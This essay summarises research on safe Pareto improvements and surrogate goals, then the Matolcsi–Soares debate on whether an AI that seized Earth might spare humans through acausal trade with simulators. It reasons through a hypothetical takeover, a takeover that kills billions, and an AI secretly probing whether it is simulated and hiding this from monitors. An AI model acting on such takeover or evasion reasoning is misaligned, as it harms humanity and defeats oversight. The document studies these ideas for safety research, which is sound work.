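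A larger body of research concerns *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives two main examples. In a simulated conflict, agents whose negotiations fail accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. An agent can also give its successor a surrogate goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal, so that threats will target the surrogate.

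For example, A could build a successor that wants certain moons not to be painted purple, and cares about this slightly more than about forests. B would then do better to threaten to paint the moons. The successor would give in exactly as often as A would have done to save the forests, so B would lose nothing by the change. If bargaining broke down, B would paint the moons and the forests would survive.

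These procedures don't require the agents to agree on what is fair, and they can also help when the disagreement point is in dispute. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* describes commitments that improve a game's payoffs without changing its strategic structure, so the players don't have to agree on how they would otherwise have played it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) applies surrogate goals to agents built on language models. The researchers see two advantages over refusing all threats: a surrogate goal doesn't harm the other player, and the agent doesn't have to judge how strong its bargaining position is.

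Agents would also need a reason to adopt such procedures. DiGiovanni and colleagues found in a 2024 paper, summarised in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, that agents have one if they are transparent enough to each other and hold certain beliefs about those that opt out. If two AIs each demanded 60% of something, the paper's procedure would leave each with at least the 40% it would have got by conceding.

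DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that this is far from guaranteed. An early AI might make a crude commitment that rules out such improvements. Agents might demand more because failing to agree would do less harm. They might also insist on different procedures, which would recreate the original dispute.

Distant agents face further difficulties. The 2024 result assumes that each agent can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, which a partner in another universe can only infer. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, but in pure acausal trade nobody can check. A surrogate goal is also useless if the threatener doesn't know about it, and a distant agent is unlikely to guess that A's successor cares about purple moons.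 AIs launched from Earth in different directions could agree on a procedure before they lost contact, but strangers would have to think of the same one independently.

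## Would an AI that had taken over spare humanity as part of such a trade?

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) specifies what each side would give in an acausal trade, which most discussions leave open. An AI that had seized control of Earth would leave humans their planet, and a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI would compensate the first AI elsewhere. Participants in a long argument in the comments quantified many of the difficulties.

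The idea goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson posted the first version Matolcsi knows of to the SL4 message board. Nick Bostrom later discussed it briefly in his book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture", meaning that an AI that suspects it is in a simulation might act to please whoever runs it. In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that decision theory wouldn't save humanity from a hostile AI. His post mostly addressed other versions, such as asking the AI for half the universe in exchange for less than half, but he responded to this one in the comments.

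### The offer

Suppose some civilisations build a superintelligence that does what they want, and go on to control a large part of their universe. Matolcsi proposes that they use a small share of it to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, an AI takes over. If it prevents anyone from building a rival but otherwise leaves the humans alone, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe.

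The AI must also change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans, who can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that harms the humans, or investigates before changing its code, gets at most a server to run on.

An AI that takes over a real planet faces the same choice without knowing that it is real. If it accepts the trade, it gives up the planet and keeps the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that it isn't in a simulation, since few simulators would create so much space, but by then it can't go back on its commitment. The humans on that planet offer nothing in return and survive because civilisations elsewhere reward AIs like this one.

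### The AI's threshold

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it is in one of these simulations with probability *p*. By sparing the humans, it gains 10 planets with probability *p* and loses one planet with probability 1 − *p*. The rest of the universe doesn't affect the comparison, because a real AI gets that either way. The AI should accept if

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means that *p* must be above 1/11, or about 9%. A payment of 100 planets would lower the threshold to about 1%.

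This calculation assumes that the AI's goal is linear in resources. It also assumes that the AI values paperclips in the simulators' universe as much as those in its own, and that simulated paperclips don't count. Gardener, the AI that wanted forests everywhere, would reason the same way.

Simulators can also reward an AI that cares only about itself, because they control the hardware it may be running on. Matolcsi originally thought they could ask more of an AI that just wants to survive. They would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that served humans, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared them, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. Suppose *p* is 10%, and handing over power in the real world would lower the AI's chance of survival by 1 percentage point. Handing over power instead of merely sparing humans would then raise its overall chance of survival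 by 0.1 × 50 = 5 points and lower it by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points. But Matolcsi later accepted that this more demanding bargain would probably fail, because other simulators could make such an AI similar offers.

Soares considers the offer to a self-interested AI a threat, which a sensible agent would ignore. Matolcsi replies that even an AI that refuses should end up glad to have existed. Whether an offer is a threat depends on what would have happened without it. The AI is better off than if nobody had created it, but worse off than if the simulators had left it alone.

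Some AIs might want things that the simulators would refuse to provide. Matolcsi's example is an AI that loves fox hunting. He would offer it 30 planets instead of 10 if it agreed to hunt robot foxes with no feelings, although the AI would find these less authentic. He accepts that there may be no such compromise for an AI whose goals are cruel enough.

### What the payers would have to spend

Civilisations that keep control of their AI can raise *p* by running more simulations. If half of all civilisations keep control and each of these simulates two takeovers, there are 50 real takeovers and 100 simulated ones for every 100 civilisations, so *p* is 100/150, or 2/3.

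More generally, if a share *w* of civilisations succeed and each runs *n* simulations, the AI's condition becomes

10*n* × *w* > 1 − *w*.

The number of simulations matters only because it determines the total number of planets that each successful civilisation pays out, 10*n*. An AI that maximises paperclips would respond the same way to a million simulations that each pay 10 planets as to one that pays 10 million. Soares and several other commenters concluded that the simulations are unnecessary, because the payers could use any method to predict whether an AI would spare its humans, and make paperclips if it would.

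Matolcsi agrees about an AI that maximises expected value and follows UDT. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might follow CDT or be less systematic, and might respond only if it thought it was probably in a simulation.

He expects the simulations to use few resources compared with the payment. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the payers could let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars, while tiny robots kept watch. Even then, each test would use only one planet, compared with a reward of ten planets.

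The AI might lose more than a planet by sparing humanity, however. The fastest way to expand into space may be to turn Earth into a factory for probes, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, permanently out of reach. If alien civilisations are expanding too, Matolcsi estimates that the AI could lose up to one part in 100 million from a year's delay.

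The table gives the least that each successful civilisation would have to pay under the two prices.

| Share of civilisations that succeed | If sparing humans costs the AI one planet | If it costs the AI one part in 100 million of its universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 part in 100 million |
| 10% | 9 planets | About 1 part in 11 million |
| 1% | 99 planets | About 1 part in a million |
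| 1 in a million | About a million planets | 1% of its universe |
| 1 in a billion | About a billion planets | More than it has |

The payment is roughly a hundred times larger at a success rate of 0.1% than in the second row, while simulating a single takeover takes the same resources. Modelling can make a possible trade unprofitable, but here the AI only has to judge how likely it is that such payers exist, and the reward takes more of the payers' resources than anything else.

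The reward also wouldn't secure a peaceful takeover. Matolcsi would reduce it in proportion to the number of people killed, but he would still give two planets to an AI that let some human population live in freedom. Losing the other eight planets would matter little to an AI that could improve its chance of winning the whole universe by using weapons of mass destruction, so it might kill billions of people during the takeover and spare the rest afterwards.

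### Are there enough survivors to pay?

Soares's first objection is that successful civilisations may be far too rare. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Someone might give humanity a 20% chance of success because she doesn't know how hard it is to control an advanced AI. But if the problem is much too hard for people as they are now, humanity fails in almost every branch that starts from today, rather than in 80% of them.

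If success requires 75 independent coincidences, each with even odds, it occurs in 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. Soares says the survivors would then struggle to buy a single star for the losers, even if they spent everything. This is about right. Common estimates put the number of stars in the observable universe between 10²² and 10²⁴, and a civilisation starting from Earth could reach only about 5% of that region, so the survivors' entire wealth would be worth between about a hundredth of a star and one star to the AI.

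But Matolcsi asks for a planet rather than a star. Soares assumed that twice as much matter is worth twice as much to the AI, and the Sun has about 330,000 times Earth's mass, so it would take roughly 18 more coincidences to make giving up a planet a bad trade. However, if sparing humans meant giving up one part in 100 million of the AI's universe, 27 coincidences would be enough. The objection therefore depends as much on how much the AI would have to give up as on how rare success is.

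Matolcsi also questions whether the branches must start from today. The civilisation that rewards the AI for sparing humanity could come from a history that diverged 200 years ago, or be entirely separate from ours, provided it was similar enough for humanity's plans to be evidence about what it would do. Many civilisations would be unsure of success before achieving it, so he expects many of them to think of hedging this way.

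Soares replied that an earlier starting point makes survivors more common but also gives them many more failed populations to rescue and less reason to care about any particular one. People who branched off last year might remember those who died, whereas people who branched off centuries ago would be choosing among countless strangers.

Another commenter argued that chance events change the outcome in far more than one branch in 2⁷⁵, using Soares's own career as an example. Suppose the risk of a takeover would have been higher by one in ten billion if he had never been born. Because his birth depended on tiny chance events, such events must change the outcome in roughly one branch in ten billion. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough to save humanity if they could start 50 years ago. His best guess was that they wouldn't be enough starting from 2024, but he hadn't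 thought about it in detail. He said he had chosen 75 as the point where a trade could no longer secure a star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

### Which AI should they pay?

His second objection is that the survivors don't know which AI to trade with. Other civilisations might lose to an AI that wants paperclips, one that wants giant gold obelisks, or one that wants something nobody has thought of. A commenter added the familiar objection that AIs could have far too many different goals for any civilisation to trade with them all.

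Matolcsi answers that each civilisation can simulate how AIs come about and reward whichever one appears. Suppose one real takeover in a thousand produces an obelisk-maker. If the simulations are accurate, one reward in a thousand also goes to an obelisk-maker. The AI's loss and its reward are both a thousand times smaller than if every AI were of its kind, so the threshold doesn't change.

Like the simulated poll of civilisations, this works only if the sample comes from roughly the right population, which Soares doubted. He compared the problem to a gas that began in one corner of a box and spread out long ago. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but almost none of the plausible arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Survivors might simulate vast numbers of plausible AIs that almost never exist in reality. If only one in a million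 of the AIs they rewarded was of a kind that did exist, the real AIs could expect a millionth of the reward.

Matolcsi replied that the AI has the same difficulty. It may know that Earth's gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and the name of the head of the company that built it. Some of these facts might be very unlikely in a real world, but the AI doesn't know which. If every detail is equally surprising whether the world is real or simulated, the AI has no reason to change *p*.

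A third commenter thought this failed for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner could work out which worlds physics produces, and would notice if its own world was one that only a simulator would invent. A young AI couldn't do this calculation, so the objection is weaker for the AI Matolcsi has in mind.

### Could the AI wait until it knows?

If an AI could find out for certain whether it was real without losing the offer, it would never need to spare a real planet. The simulators therefore disqualify any AI that investigates before committing. Openly investigating is then no better for the AI than refusing, because either way it gets nothing if it is in a simulation and keeps one extra planet if it is real.

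The AI could still gain by investigating in secret, but Matolcsi doubts that a young AI could hide this from simulators who control its senses and can monitor its thoughts. The simulators might also tamper with its reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances of success. A real AI that reached a low estimate could then not trust it. Matolcsi isn't sure that such tampering would be ethical. Another commenter warned that any plan to fool young superintelligences might provoke retaliation from mature ones.

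Timing is also a problem for the trade, because the AI gives up the most during and just after the takeover, when it is least able to predict what distant civilisations will do. If its early choices don't depend on whether those civilisations would reward them, the civilisations have no reason to do so. One commenter thought that a binding promise by humanity might help, but only if other civilisations made similar promises.

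The simulations would raise ethical problems because they would contain people living through an AI takeover, some of whom might suffer terribly. Matolcsi would prefer to fill them with actors or with simulated people who have no experiences. If the AI could detect the substitution, he would give everyone in the simulations an afterlife good enough to make them grateful for having lived. An actor can't replace the AI, so the AI might have to be conscious. The AI's trading partners might avoid these problems if they could predict its choice without simulating it in full.

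### Would the survivors want to pay?

Soares also guessed that survivors would rather keep their resources. He thinks one large universe full of flourishing people is worth more than two universes half the size, so he wouldn't give up part of it to save people elsewhere. Anyone who values planets linearly would also refuse this trade, because it means giving up ten planets to save one.

The trade works because some people value Earth much more than ten distant planets. Matolcsi says he cares far more about his friends and their children not being killed than about a slightly larger future. The trade resembles the earlier example where only one trader had diminishing returns. Not everyone has to agree to it, because a small minority could give up the planets from its own share of the universe.

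Those people might change their minds once they were safe. Matolcsi wrote partly to bind his future self in case this happened. A critic compared this to a child who commits his adult self to spending all his money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a promise if it took only one part in 100 million of his money. The critic answered that people today get little from their last dollar, but people in the far future may value each extra planet as much as the one before, so giving up even a tiny share would be a real sacrifice to them.

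If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that survivors will keep the promise, an offer of 10 planets is worth 5, and the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6.

Survivors could also help the victims without giving any AI something in return. They could simulate a doomed world, remove the people who were about to die from the simulation, and let them live in the survivors' universe. This would satisfy someone who cared only that such people went on living somewhere. Matolcsi wants Earth's society to continue where it is, but admits that this preference may not be coherent. He had become more sympathetic to the opposing view over the previous year, but still thought that a few planets were little to give up.

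### Competing offers

Even if survivors are willing to trade, someone else might offer more. Soares imagines an AI in another branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the first AI turns its last planet into staples. But if both AIs value every planet equally, any exchange rate that benefits one hurts the other. People who care especially about Earth, however, can make an offer that leaves both sides better off. Matolcsi expects few other agents to have a special interest in Earth, though he can't rule it out.

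AIs that have already taken over could also run simulations of their own. One commenter suggested that they could use little compute, simulating just enough detail to fool a young AI and convince it that it was almost certainly in a simulation with nothing to gain by sparing anyone. These simulations alone would not change the AI's decision. Suppose it gives an 80% chance to being in such a simulation, where it gets nothing whatever it does, and 10% each to being in a simulation that rewards sparing humans and to being real. By sparing the humans, it expects to gain 0.1 × 10 = 1 planet and lose 0.1. To change its decision, the other AIs would have to reward it for refusing, and Matolcsi points out that the rewards take more resources than the simulations.

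Another commenter asked why people don't already act on the same argument. If the descendants of crows rule some other branch, they might reward humans for treating crows well here. Early relatives of crocodiles might have had far more chances than primates to produce a civilisation, and so have much more to offer. Matolcsi thinks this gives people a little extra reason to be kind to animals. But he doubts that crow-descended rulers would care much about ordinary crows, or that any crow ever worried about losing to primates and resolved to trade for mercy. Some future humans will remember fearing AI, so he expects them to have a stronger motive.

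### Is it like insurance?

Some commenters found the proposal easier to understand as insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will keep control of their AIs agree that those that do will compensate the other civilisations' AIs for sparing their people. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. If every survivor compensates the AIs on the other planets, people are lost only when all three planets fail, which reduces the risk to each planet's people from 50% to 12.5%.

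The benefit depends on the three planets' outcomes being independent. If the problem is either easy enough for all three to solve or too hard for all three, then either no planet needs the insurance or nobody is left to pay for it. Soares thinks much of the danger is correlated in this way.

Soares also thinks competent civilisations wouldn't join an insurance pool with incompetent ones, just as nobody would share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. The smoker has to rely on charity. A commenter replied that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten, before anyone knew who would smoke. The same updateless reasoning recommends paying $100 after the coin has landed tails. Soares answered that a capable civilisation could quickly learn that it was competent and find better uses for its insurance budget, and he compared the deal to a contract that becomes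 void if anyone reads the fine print.

The same commenter thought that more than 0.1% of similarly competent civilisations would survive even in pessimistic cases. At 0.1%, each survivor would have 999 others to rescue. If each rescue required one part in 100 million of a universe, the total would be about one part in 100,000. A civilisation willing to devote a thousandth of its resources to insurance would have more than enough for that, but far too little if only one civilisation in a billion survived. As a "wild guess", the commenter put the chance that insurance schemes would matter at 35% on his own view of the risk and 20% on Soares's.

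### Where the argument ended

The dispute over which AIs to reward went on until Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on how a panel of judges would settle it. Soares accepted, but while they were working out the terms, Matolcsi persuaded him that part of his argument was wrong, because survivors wouldn't have to invent plausible AIs. They could hide their presence, watch real alien civilisations in their own region, and reward any AI there that took over and spared its makers. Soares also agreed that even AIs invented by the simulators could make the trade work, as long as no AI could tell whether it was one of them.

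He then argued that the hiding was unnecessary. Suppose the survivors would give two stars to an AI that had left its makers one. They could instead approach the AI openly, buy its makers for one star and give the makers a second star to live on. Each party would end up with as many stars as under the first deal. This is ordinary trade with aliens who arrive later, and an AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to keep its makers alive, or at least to store copies of their minds.

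Soares expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant, since aliens might buy human minds for their own purposes. He still thinks it fair to say that the AI would kill everyone, though he concedes that the share of aliens who would act out of obligation isn't negligible. Matolcsi would keep some of the original simulations, because a real AI might discover that no aliens were within reach.

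After the discussion, Matolcsi also withdrew his firmer commitment to the scheme, because he was persuaded that unconditional promises could expose people to blackmail. He now promises to support something like it if humanity succeeds, he is alive to see it, and nobody has found a serious new objection. He still thinks there is a strong argument against putting the chance of an AI killing literally everyone above 80%. But he doesn't consider the scheme a reliable defence, partly because an AI might dismiss the idea and take Earth anyway.
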